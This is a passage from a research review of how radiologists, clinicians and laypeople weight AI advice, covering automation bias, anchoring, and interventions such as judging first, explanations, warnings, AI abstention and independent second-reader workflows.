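A radiologist who combined the AI's evidence and their own judgement perfectly would give each a weight of 1, provided that they counted only what the AI added to their own reading. The researchers estimated the weights from the 68 radiologists who had read the same cases both with and without AI. The estimates were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for the radiologist's own judgement.

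Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a disease at 20%, and the AI's prediction is independent evidence that should multiply the odds by four. Giving both full weight would raise the probability to 50%. With the estimated weights, it rises only to about 30%.

Besides underweighting the AI's prediction, the radiologists treated it as independent of their own reading, and this second mistake made them worse. Underweighting alone should still have left them with some gain, because they would have moved in the right direction, though not far enough.

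This mistake can lead a radiologist to change an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist who notices a shadow puts the probability at 50%, while the AI's estimate is 30%. Because 30% is above the usual 10%, it looks like further evidence of disease, and the model predicts that the radiologist will raise their estimate to about 59%. But if the AI's estimate reflects the same shadow, the radiologist may need to lower theirs.

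To estimate how often this happens, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' unaided readings by how the AI's prediction should have affected them.

| If the radiologist treats the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, without overshooting | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Moves the right way, but may overshoot | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
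| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

The three changes, weighted by how common they are, add up to almost nothing, which matches the flat average. The model describes the pattern well but does not show how the radiologists reasoned. They may have reasoned badly about probabilities, or reasoned correctly from a mistaken idea of how the AI worked.

These radiologists gave the AI's predictions about a quarter of the weight they deserved, yet the predictions still misled them in many cases. They combined the predictions with their own judgement poorly. As a result, Agarwal and colleagues calculate, a hospital would usually do best to let either the AI or an unaided radiologist decide a case, and only rarely a radiologist who had seen the AI's prediction.

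Experience did not reliably predict who gained from the AI, as Yu and colleagues had found. Agarwal and colleagues point to Daniel Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a replication with radiologists, in which those with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. Radiologists who know which of their judgements are unreliable can save the AI's help for those cases, but long practice does not necessarily teach them which ones they are.

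### Distrust of the AI or overconfidence?

People can underuse advice because they underrate the adviser or overrate themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the two explanations in an online experiment with American adults who were not professional fact-checkers. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the internet before they answered. They also saw OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted so that, for example, about 80% of statements rated at 80% were true. Participants earned more for greater accuracy.

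In the first stage, 1,501 people were right 73.5% of the time with the AI's help, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone. People did better than the AI when the probability it gave was near 50%, but they would have done better to copy it when that probability was below 33% or above 69%.

The participants were far too sure of their own findings. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false. In a second stage, participants made some judgements without seeing the AI's probability. Using data from this stage, the researchers estimated that correcting participants' overconfidence alone would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting only the weight they gave the AI would raise it by 0.1 points.

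In the model used for the radiologists, the laypeople gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6. Both groups therefore weighted their own evidence at least twice as heavily as the AI's. The radiologists did so mainly by underweighting the AI's evidence, and the laypeople mainly by overweighting their own.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals tend to understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. If so, the two groups would give advice little weight for different reasons and would need different remedies. But the groups did different tasks with different AI systems, and their results were estimated using different methods. The national security forecasters described earlier also don't fit this hypothesis well, because they were professionals whose reluctance to take advice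 looks more like overconfidence.

The AI also affected how hard people looked for evidence. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% probability of being true than when it gave it 50%. The estimated damage to the quality of people's own evidence was small overall. It was clearest on statements that the AI rated as probably false, where people's own evidence would have given the right answer about 3 percentage points less often.

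### Right answers abandoned and wrong answers kept

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, found that clinicians more often kept a wrong diagnosis despite right AI advice than gave up a right one after wrong advice. They call the first mistake disuse and the second misuse. Studies of automation bias concentrate on misuse. The researchers combined six diagnostic simulations, in which more than 300 medical professionals recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer.

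Across the simulations, clinicians corrected a wrong answer about a third of the time when the AI gave the right one, and abandoned a right answer about a sixth of the time when the AI gave a wrong one.

Suppose clinicians and an AI are each right in 80 of 100 cases with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. The AI will contradict 16 of the clinicians' right answers and 16 of their wrong ones. At the rates above, the clinicians will abandon about three of the right answers, correct about five of the wrong ones and leave the other 11 uncorrected. Their accuracy will rise by two to three percentage points, similar to the improvement of 2 to 3.5 points that Cabitza and colleagues report.

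Not all of the 11 uncorrected errors are evidence of stubbornness. When an equally accurate clinician and AI disagree in this example, each is right half the time, so a clinician with no other information would do equally well by always switching or never switching. Rejecting the AI's advice becomes a failure of judgement when the AI is known to be more accurate, or when something about the case suggests that the clinician is wrong.

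Misuse was more common among the Swedish physicians and students who judged images of eardrums. They gave up 54% of their right answers after wrong advice, compared with about 16% here. They were also much less accurate on those images to begin with.

Cabitza and colleagues summarise reliance in a single score, the share of cases in which people used the advice appropriately. The average was 28%, which they class as poor. But when the clinician and the AI are both right, the case counts as appropriate only if the clinician becomes more confident. A clinician who was always right and already certain could not become more confident, and so would score zero even with a perfect AI. The 28% therefore does not mean that clinicians misused the advice in the other 72% of cases.

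*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) seems to confirm that disuse is the bigger problem, but it analyses the same experiments. Both papers cover 12 radiologists who read knee MRI scans, 21 clinicians who read heart tracings, seven orthopaedic specialists who examined spinal X-rays and 274 people who watched endoscopy videos. The two papers count as one body of evidence, and nearly nine in ten participants come from the endoscopy simulations. The reliance score also depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. For the heart tracings, it is 17% in one paper and 52% in the other.

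Campagner and colleagues add a comparison by expertise. In the MRI experiment, the AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as the radiologists working without it. The table gives approximate rates, calculated from the published odds ratios, for cases where the AI disagreed with the radiologist and offered no explanation.

| | Specialists | Sub-specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | 23% | 15% |
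| Abandoned a right answer after wrong advice | 10% | 6% |

The sub-specialists, who had the narrower expertise, made fewer new errors but also corrected fewer existing ones. This suggests general resistance to advice more than skill at recognising bad advice. With only 12 radiologists, however, chance could explain the difference between the groups.

The heart-tracing experiment shows a similar pattern with an AI that could help participants more. The AI was right 70% of the time, compared with 56% for participants alone. Novices who saw its advice without an explanation changed about a quarter of their answers, always to agree with it, and benefited more than any other group. Experts changed fewer than one answer in ten and often kept wrong answers when the AI disagreed. The orthopaedic specialists, by contrast, accepted most of the right advice, but that study had only seven of them judging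 12 images.

Resistance may also fade with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI that flags pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags at first and 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them.

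The fall in rejections could mean that the radiologists had learned to trust a good system, or that they had stopped checking it carefully. We cannot tell which from agreement rates without a record of who was right. Radiologists in the study also sometimes diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged. In 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days of these diagnoses, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of the diagnoses may have been mistaken, but treatment can also dissolve a clot, and doctors do not choose patients for follow-up scans at random.

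### Three reasons for moving less

When experts are less swayed by wrong advice, it may be because their own estimates are more precise, because they detect the particular error, or because they resist advice in general.

| Reason | Response to right advice | Response to wrong advice | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More precise own estimate | Moves less, because there is less to gain | Moves less | Neuroradiologists reading brain scans |
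| Detection of specific errors | Follows it | Rejects it | Radiologists in the chest X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues |
| General resistance | Moves too little | Moves less | Dermatologists, national security forecasters |

The neuroradiologists fit the first explanation well, because they were already accurate without help. The experts in the skin cancer experiment by Tschandl and colleagues fit it too, because they resisted the AI more when they were confident, and they were usually right when they were confident.

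The best-supported answer is that experts discount advice in general. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues kept most of their answers when the AI contradicted them, whether those answers were right or wrong. The auditors who discounted evidence because it came from an AI stayed closer to a client's biased figure.

Detection is the hardest of the three to demonstrate. In Gaube and colleagues' study, the gap between how often participants accepted right and wrong suggestions was much wider for radiologists than for other physicians. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public and rejected right advice about as often as the public did, which would also suggest detection if the count of rejections were more reliable. But people can produce such a gap without examining the advice if they know when they are unsure.

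Suppose an expert and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The expert is sure of 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and unsure of 40, of which 16 are right. Whenever they are unsure, the expert switches to the AI's answer without looking at its reasons. They correct 24 of their 30 wrong answers (80%) and abandon 16 of their 70 right ones (23%). The 57-point gap comes entirely from the expert knowing which of their own answers are likely to be wrong, though it could be mistaken for skill at spotting the AI's mistakes.

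To tell whether experts recognise wrong advice or discount all advice, researchers could compare how people respond to right and wrong advice on cases where they were equally confident and accurate beforehand. They could also ask people to think aloud, as Ekaterina Jussupow and colleagues did in 2021 with 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians who received both right and wrong advice from an AI. The team concluded that wrong diagnoses often arose because physicians failed to monitor their own reasoning or the system.

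The distinction matters more as AI improves. If the AI's typical error in the earlier example falls from 10 to 5, the expert's best weight on its advice rises from 0.5 to 0.8. An error of 30 then moves the expert 24 points, as far as it used to move the novice. Experts who are protected by the precision of their own estimates will lose much of that protection if they respond sensibly to a better system, although large errors should also become rarer.

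Discounting all advice still protects people from wrong advice, but it sacrifices more accuracy as AI improves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated how accurate their fact-checkers would be with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, if they responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. With GPT-4o, people who saw the AI's probabilities were slightly more accurate than the AI alone, at 74.1% compared with 73.3% on a sample of 5,000 statements. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they would be right 83.0% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the AI alone.

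## Which conditions reduce anchoring among experts?

Researchers have tested many ways to stop people from following wrong AI advice, but mostly on students and online workers. None of the few methods tested on experts clearly reduced the influence of wrong advice without also making experts use less of the right advice. This is a problem because many experts already give AI advice too little weight.

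### Recording a judgement first

When professionals must record their own answer before seeing the AI's, they have to examine the case themselves. This should prevent the weak form of automation bias, in which people never look at the evidence that contradicts the system.

The most detailed test with experts is *Who Goes First?*, by Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022). Nineteen veterinary radiologists, with a median of nine years' experience, looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's output alongside the image. The other eight recorded their judgements first, then saw the output and could revise them. The output gave a confidence level for every finding, with a red flag on those at 60% or above.

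| | AI-first | Judgement-first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Reported a finding at 55–59% confidence (no flag) | 20% | 25% |
| Reported a finding at 60–65% confidence (flag) | 48% | 40% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The last two rows cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree, so that the correct answer is fairly certain.

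The rows on either side of the 60% threshold show the anchoring most clearly. The AI's confidence differs by only a few points between them, but the AI-first radiologists reported findings more than twice as often when it was just high enough for a flag. After adjusting for the general trend, Fogliato and colleagues estimated a jump of 24 percentage points at the threshold for the AI-first group and 11 for the judgement-first group. The judgement-first radiologists hardly changed their answers after they saw the flags, so most of their jump probably reflects real differences between the images. The flags therefore raised the AI-first group's reporting by perhaps 13 points.

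Judgement-first radiologists did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right. If those differences are real, seeing the AI first gives better results on average unless the AI is wrong in more than a third of cases:

2 × share of cases where the AI is right = 4 × share where it is wrong

The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and overall accuracy was almost the same in both groups, at 91% and 90%. The AI alone was right on 94% of all findings.

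Anchoring also seemed to depend on how serious the finding was. Among flagged findings that were not critical to the animal's health, the AI-first group reported 76% and the judgement-first group 65%. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Experts may examine a case more carefully when an error could be fatal, but the researchers decided to compare critical and non-critical findings only after they had seen the results.

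The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of 10,560 judgements after seeing the AI's recommendations, and kept about 95% of those that the AI contradicted. Their own first answer may have acted as an anchor, as people's own rough calculations did in Tversky and Kahneman's multiplication experiment. They may also have kept their answers because reopening a finished case takes effort and people tend to look for evidence that they were right. Fogliato and colleagues also cite research in which people regretted reversing a decision more than keeping it, even when the reversal improved the outcome.

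Recording a judgement first can therefore lead people to anchor on their own view instead of the AI's. This helps if the person is more accurate than the AI, but these radiologists were less accurate. They also rated the AI as less useful than the AI-first group did, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The procedure did not take noticeably longer, although people often object that it would.

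In the Milan mammogram experiment, radiologists who recorded their own judgement first still abandoned at least a third of their correct categories after wrong advice. Neighbouring mammogram categories are easy to confuse, so those radiologists may have been less committed to their answers than people who had decided whether a dog's lung was abnormal. If so, judging first helps least when experts are unsure, which is also when wrong advice is most likely to sway them.

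### Explanations

An explanation might help an expert notice that the AI relied on something irrelevant. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 study in *JAMA*. Physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the participants saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

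Some of the predictions came from AI models with a systematic bias. The explanations made the bias fairly obvious, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. For example, they highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

According to the summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points from their unaided level when they saw a normal model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points from that level when they saw a biased model's predictions, and explanations did not significantly reduce the drop.

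These clinicians surely knew that weak bones do not cause pneumonia, but they may not have known that a highlighted area is supposed to show what influenced the AI, or they may not have looked at it closely. Either way, their domain expertise could not help until they understood the explanation, which takes some AI knowledge.

Most studies in which explanations appear to help do not test whether they reduce anchoring. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all the advice in that study was right, so an explanation that only made people more willing to agree would have produced the same result.

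In another experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase could be due to chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the review that describes the experiment, counts it among the few with a low risk of bias. However, the neurosurgeons completed the rounds in a fixed order, so practice could explain some of the gain.

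The Milan experiment provides the best evidence that explanations protect experts from anchoring. With heatmaps, radiologists followed the AI's wrong categories about half as often, although the experiment's design may explain part of that drop.

Written explanations may be riskier because they can make a wrong answer sound reasonable. In the study by Xu and colleagues, they made laypeople more likely to follow both right and wrong skin diagnoses. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on tutoring decisions. When the AI gave only its answer and the answer was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the online workers 75.5%. When the only explanation it gave was written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Persuasive reasoning may have removed the tutors' advantage, but the lack of a significant difference does not show that it did.

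In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) similarly conclude that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users but are often not enough to improve their decisions or reduce automation bias. They recommend explanations that encourage people to check the answer independently.

How convincing an explanation is may matter less than whether it helps people check the AI's suggestion. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while links to sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. A source gives readers evidence from outside the AI, but an explanation may only repeat the AI's mistake in more detail.

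### The effort of checking

David Lyell and Enrico Coiera proposed in 2017 that automation bias depends on verification complexity, the mental work needed to check whether the system is right. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed multitasking, because pilots and machine operators tended to miss errors when they did several things at once. Lyell and Coiera pointed out that clinicians also miss errors when they have only one task, if checking the advice is hard enough.

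A simple inequality shows why this could affect experts and novices differently. A check is worth the effort if

chance the AI is wrong × chance the check finds the error × harm avoided > effort of the check

Expertise protects people partly by making checks faster and more effective, but a more reliable AI gives experts less reason to check. Suppose avoiding an error is worth 100 minutes of work and the AI is wrong in 5% of cases. A novice needs five minutes for a check that finds 40% of errors. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 2 minutes, so the check is not worthwhile. An expert needs two minutes and finds 80% of errors, so the expected benefit is 4 minutes and the check is worthwhile. If the AI improves until it is wrong in only 2% of cases, the expert's expected benefit falls to 1.6 minutes, which is less than the time the check takes.

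*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested several designs meant to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait while it loaded. The 199 participants were online workers who looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. The simulated AI gave a wrong answer a quarter of the time because it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate.

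| Choosing which ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with simple explanation | AI with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

With forced thinking, people followed a quarter fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions, but they were still right far less often on those questions than people who had no AI. Forced thinking also seems to have made people less accurate when the AI was right, which nearly cancelled out the gain. Wrong suggestions made up a quarter of the total, so the overall scores imply that people were right about 67% of the time after a correct suggestion with forced thinking, compared with 72% without it.

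Participants also considered the forced-thinking designs more complex. Forced thinking could work for experts, who have more knowledge to draw on during a pause, but the experiment cannot show that. An expert who already looks carefully at each case might gain nothing from a pause.

Extra effort can also increase anchoring if it comes at the wrong point. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online participants to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Half only had to say whether each figure was right. The others also had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, so disagreeing took more work than agreeing.

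Participants who had to supply corrections missed more of the AI's errors, as the researchers expected, but also rejected fewer of its correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared in a model that adjusted for other factors. The extra work mainly made people more inclined to agree with the AI and did not improve their judgment of when to agree. A hospital that requires a written justification for rejecting an AI's advice, but not for accepting it, could have the same problem.

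The kinds of errors people caught fit the idea of verification complexity well. They noticed 82% of mistyped or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules, even though every screen included a summary of the rules. Domain expertise should help most with these errors, since an emissions accountant would already know the rules, but the experiment did not include a group of emissions accountants.

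Beck and colleagues also found that people with negative attitudes to AI were more accurate. Suspicion helped because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. Someone who rejected every figure would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted every figure 43%. With an AI that is usually right, the same suspicion would have reduced accuracy.

### Warnings and training

A warning should lower people's estimate of how reliable the AI is, which gives them more reason to check. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested this in three experiments with students and online participants. People classified pictures of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A supposed AI helped them with the first 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of which had the same 60–40 split between colours. They then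 classified 25 more without it.

| Experiment | Participants | What people read about the AI | Errors on samples where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 175 | "20% wrong" | 13% |
| | | "80% correct" | 20% |
| | | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| Second | 198 | General warning about errors and bias | About 17% |
| | | No warning | About 30% |
| Third | 243 | General warning about errors and bias | 32% |
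| | | No warning | 35% |
| | | General warning, but no AI help | 4% |

The warnings appeared to work in the first two experiments. In the third, which repeated the second with an extra group, the three-point difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups with AI help made about eight times as many errors on these samples as the group without it.

The warning had a clearer effect in the third experiment after the AI was switched off. People who had used the AI without a warning still made its mistake on 24% of the relevant samples. The rate was 15% for people who had read the warning and 6% for people who had never had AI help. The warning may therefore have reduced what people learned from the AI more than their reliance on it while it was on.

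Warnings hardly changed how people performed when the AI was right. But the task was so easy that people with no AI were nearly always right on most samples, so people could reject the AI's help without losing much accuracy. A radiologist who becomes suspicious of a useful system could lose considerably more accuracy.

Stronger warnings may do harm. In a study by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, described in TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, people classified images with an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging participants to distrust the AI did not improve their performance and tended to reduce it.

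There is little evidence on experts, and reviewers describe it inconsistently. Kupfer and colleagues studied error warnings in personnel selection. In *Can Less Be More?*, De Vries, Franke and Schrills report that awareness of errors led experts and novices to review candidates more thoroughly and reduced automation bias. Vicente and Matute cite the same study as evidence that warnings do not clearly protect people's decisions. Both descriptions could be fair if the warnings made people check more without much improving their final choices.

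Training aims to teach people about AI so that they know when to doubt it. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a short lesson with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. One group read for about four minutes about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it well, while the other read only a brief introduction. Both groups then solved eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong.

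| | Read the lesson | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 63% | 81% |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 49% | 56% |
| Difference | 14 points | 25 points |

The lesson significantly reduced students' acceptance of right answers, but not of wrong ones. The students became more sceptical but no better at telling the two apart. They reported knowing more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but hardly more about its limitations, which they needed to understand for this task.

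The experiment was small, and students who rejected ChatGPT's answer had to choose from options that no longer included it, so anyone who rejected a right answer was bound to get the puzzle wrong. Other lessons have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a five-minute text that reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance in an earlier experiment, and another that reduced over-reliance by warning people that AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) also reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how school students used a language model in a science task.

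The text about unfamiliar data may be a good model for training experts because it explained when the AI was likely to fail. A general lesson about ChatGPT gives little help with a particular puzzle. For a radiologist, the equivalent would be learning which kinds of image a system tends to misread.

Knowing about AI may make clinicians less prone to anchoring, but the evidence is indirect. In a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, described by Puppart and Aru, clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who said they were extremely familiar with it. But the researchers did not assign clinicians to learn about machine learning, and those who were already familiar with it may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

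### Stated confidence and silence

An AI that expresses less confidence when it is more likely to be wrong could help people decide which answers to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites an experiment in which people were less likely to over-rely on wrong answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but…", although the effect depended on the wording. Hedging helps only if it distinguishes good answers from bad ones. If an AI hedged everything, people would learn to give all its answers less weight or to ignore the hedges.

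Experts may also pay less attention to a confidence level than to a simple verdict. The veterinary radiologists could see the AI's exact confidence for every finding, yet the AI-first group responded strongly to whether it was high enough to trigger a flag. Showing the confidence without the flag might have reduced that response, but Fogliato and colleagues did not test this.

The AI could also withhold advice when it is unsure. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. The researchers chose at random when it would withhold advice, so that the advice it gave was equally good in both conditions.

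When the AI sometimes withheld advice, people who considered themselves financial experts became more willing to accept the advice they did receive. People with low opinions of their own expertise tended to become less willing. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people welcome fewer interruptions because they find it tiring to compare every recommendation with their own view, while less confident people miss the help. When the AI always gave advice, the confident group accepted less of it over time, and withholding some advice reduced that decline.

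An AI that gives advice only when its confidence is high would be useful for experts who reject too much good advice. But the AI in the experiment never gave bad advice, so the results do not show whether withholding uncertain advice reduces anchoring on errors. Withholding it could make people more likely to anchor on each remaining error, because they might assume that any advice the AI does give must be right.

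In an invented example, an AI gives wrong advice in 100 of 1,000 cases, and experts follow it in 30 of them. A new version gives no advice in the cases where it is least confident, which removes 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations. If experts follow half of the remaining 40, they make 20 errors because of the AI, down from 30. If they trust the new version more and follow 80%, they make 32. Abstention therefore helps only if the AI is good at identifying the cases it is likely to get wrong and experts' trust does not rise too far.

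### Using the AI without making it an adviser

People can't anchor on an AI's answer if they never see it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a workflow in which a person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides the case without seeing the AI's answer.

If all three make independent errors, the workflow is right when at least two of them are right:

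accuracy = p × a + p² × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × a × p

Here p is each person's accuracy and a is the AI's. If both are 80%, the overall accuracy is 0.64 + 0.128 + 0.128 = 89.6%.

Real gains are smaller because people and AI systems often find the same cases difficult. Berger and colleagues used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, including diagnoses by dermatologists and by endoscopists looking for abnormal growths in the bowel. They calculated that putting people's unaided judgements through the new workflow would have been 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than giving people the AI's advice. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points across the ten datasets.

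The workflow removes anchoring, and this gain comes from accepting more of the AI's correct answers, although more of the AI's errors also get through. When the AI contradicted people who saw its advice, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. In the new workflow, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and rejected its answer in 47% of the cases where it was wrong.

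In 1,000 cases, the AI would contradict the first person correctly in about 210 and wrongly in about 130.

| Outcome in 1,000 cases | AI as adviser | Independent AI and second person |
|---|---|---|
| AI's right answer becomes final after a disagreement | 71 | 149 |
| AI's wrong answer becomes final after a disagreement | 26 | 69 |

The second person accepts nearly three times as many wrong AI answers but also confirms 78 more right ones, which more than offsets the added errors. The workflow mainly corrects people's tendency to reject good advice. It would be a poor choice where one particular kind of AI error is very harmful, or where the AI is much less accurate than its 77% average in these data.

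Low performers gained 8 percentage points more from this workflow than from AI advice, and high performers gained 1.9 points more. In one dataset on dermatologists, the workflow improved accuracy by 3 points, while adding an explanation to the AI's advice did not improve on the advice alone.

A second person also costs money, and would be needed in the 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, where the first person and the AI disagreed. When the first person and the AI agree, nobody else reviews the case, even if both have made the same mistake. Berger and colleagues combined past judgements rather than running the workflow in a clinic. In a clinic, the second doctor would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed on each case, which could make the second doctor more careful, or more inclined to guess what the AI had said.

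Another alternative is an AI that responds to the expert's ideas without proposing an answer. In an experiment by de Vries and colleagues, 11 physicians and 10 medical students made decisions about children's broken forearms using two systems. One recommended a diagnosis and treatment, and the other let them test and compare their own hypotheses. The effect of changing systems did not differ significantly between the two groups. The students seemed to do worse with the hypothesis-testing system when its output was wrong, and the physicians did not, but each person saw only a few such cases. Experts may benefit more from this kind of system because being able to test hypotheses is probably more useful to people who can think of good ones.

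### Accountability, pay and feedback

People who expect to have to justify a decision have a reason to check it first. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with students in a simulated flight task. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who did not.

In a 1998 simulator study of professional pilots by the same researchers and Susan Heers, however, telling pilots that they would be accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. The instruction may have added little to the responsibility pilots normally feel, or careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

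What people are accountable for also matters. Bail judges who faced elections had a political reason to follow recommendations to detain, and doing so did not make them noticeably more accurate. A professional who must justify only disagreeing with the AI has a reason to agree with it, as Beck and colleagues' participants did when disagreeing meant extra work. A fairer rule would require the same justification for accepting the AI's answer as for rejecting it.

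Paying people for accuracy has had small effects at best. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a chance of a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which an AI was usually wrong. People who could consult it were right 9% of the time without a financial incentive and 16% with one, compared with 27% for people who had no AI. The incentive recovered about two fifths of the lost accuracy. Neither experiment tested professionals, who already have more at stake than a small bonus.

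Feedback could help by showing people which of their own judgements are unreliable. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a tutorial that corrected people's views of their own ability improved reliance on AI among those who had overrated themselves but worsened it among those who had underrated themselves, perhaps because they became too confident to take good advice. It had no significant effect across the two groups combined. The participants were not experts, but the result suggests that experienced professionals would need feedback tailored to their own errors, since some are overconfident and others are not.

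Learning the outcome of each case is not always enough to reduce anchoring. The physicians who treated the invented Lyndsay syndrome got immediate feedback, but because they followed the AI's labels, they didn't see the cases that would have exposed its error. Feedback on an AI's errors works best if some cases show what would have happened if the expert had ignored the AI.

### How the conditions compare

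| Condition | Effect on following wrong advice | Effect on using right advice | Evidence among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording a judgement first | Small reduction at best | Probably a small reduction | Limited: small studies of radiologists |
| Explanations | No reliable reduction; written ones can increase it | Sometimes an increase | Fairly good: 457 clinicians, plus smaller imaging studies |
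| Forced thinking | Fell from 64% to 48% | Probably a small reduction | None: online workers |
| Extra work to reject the AI | More errors missed | Fewer right answers rejected | None: online workers |
| Warnings about errors | Reduction in two of three experiments | Little change on an easy task | Weak: one disputed study of personnel selection |
| Short lessons about AI | Mixed results | Clear reduction in one small study | None: students; indirect evidence from clinicians |
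| Stated confidence | Reduction with some wordings | Unclear | Indirect: veterinary radiologists responded more to flags |
| AI that sometimes stays silent | Not tested | Increase among self-rated experts, probable decrease among others | None: participants rated their own expertise |
| Independent AI with a second person | More wrong AI answers become final | Many more right ones become final | Moderate: recalculated from real doctors' judgements |
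| Accountability for accuracy | Reduction among students, no clear change among pilots | Little evidence | Weak: one simulator study |
| Payment for accuracy | None or a small reduction | Little evidence | None |
| Feedback on one's own skill | Better reliance for people who overrate themselves | Worse reliance for people who underrate themselves | None |

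## Would the specialists who approve wider AI authority be protected?

A radiologist who follows a wrong AI recommendation may harm one patient, but a hospital committee that lets the AI clear normal mammograms without a radiologist is deciding for every later patient. Regulators, military officials and safety reviewers at AI companies face similar choices about how much a system should decide on its own. They may also have an AI-written analysis that summarises the test results, weighs the risks and recommends an answer.

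Kahn and colleagues point out that by October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias among personnel who "use or approve the use of military AI capabilities".

In the experiments, radiologists, physicians, judges and auditors assessed single cases, such as a scan, a dose or a defendant. They did not decide how much the system should do without them, so any conclusion about approvers depends on how closely that decision resembles a judgement about a single case.

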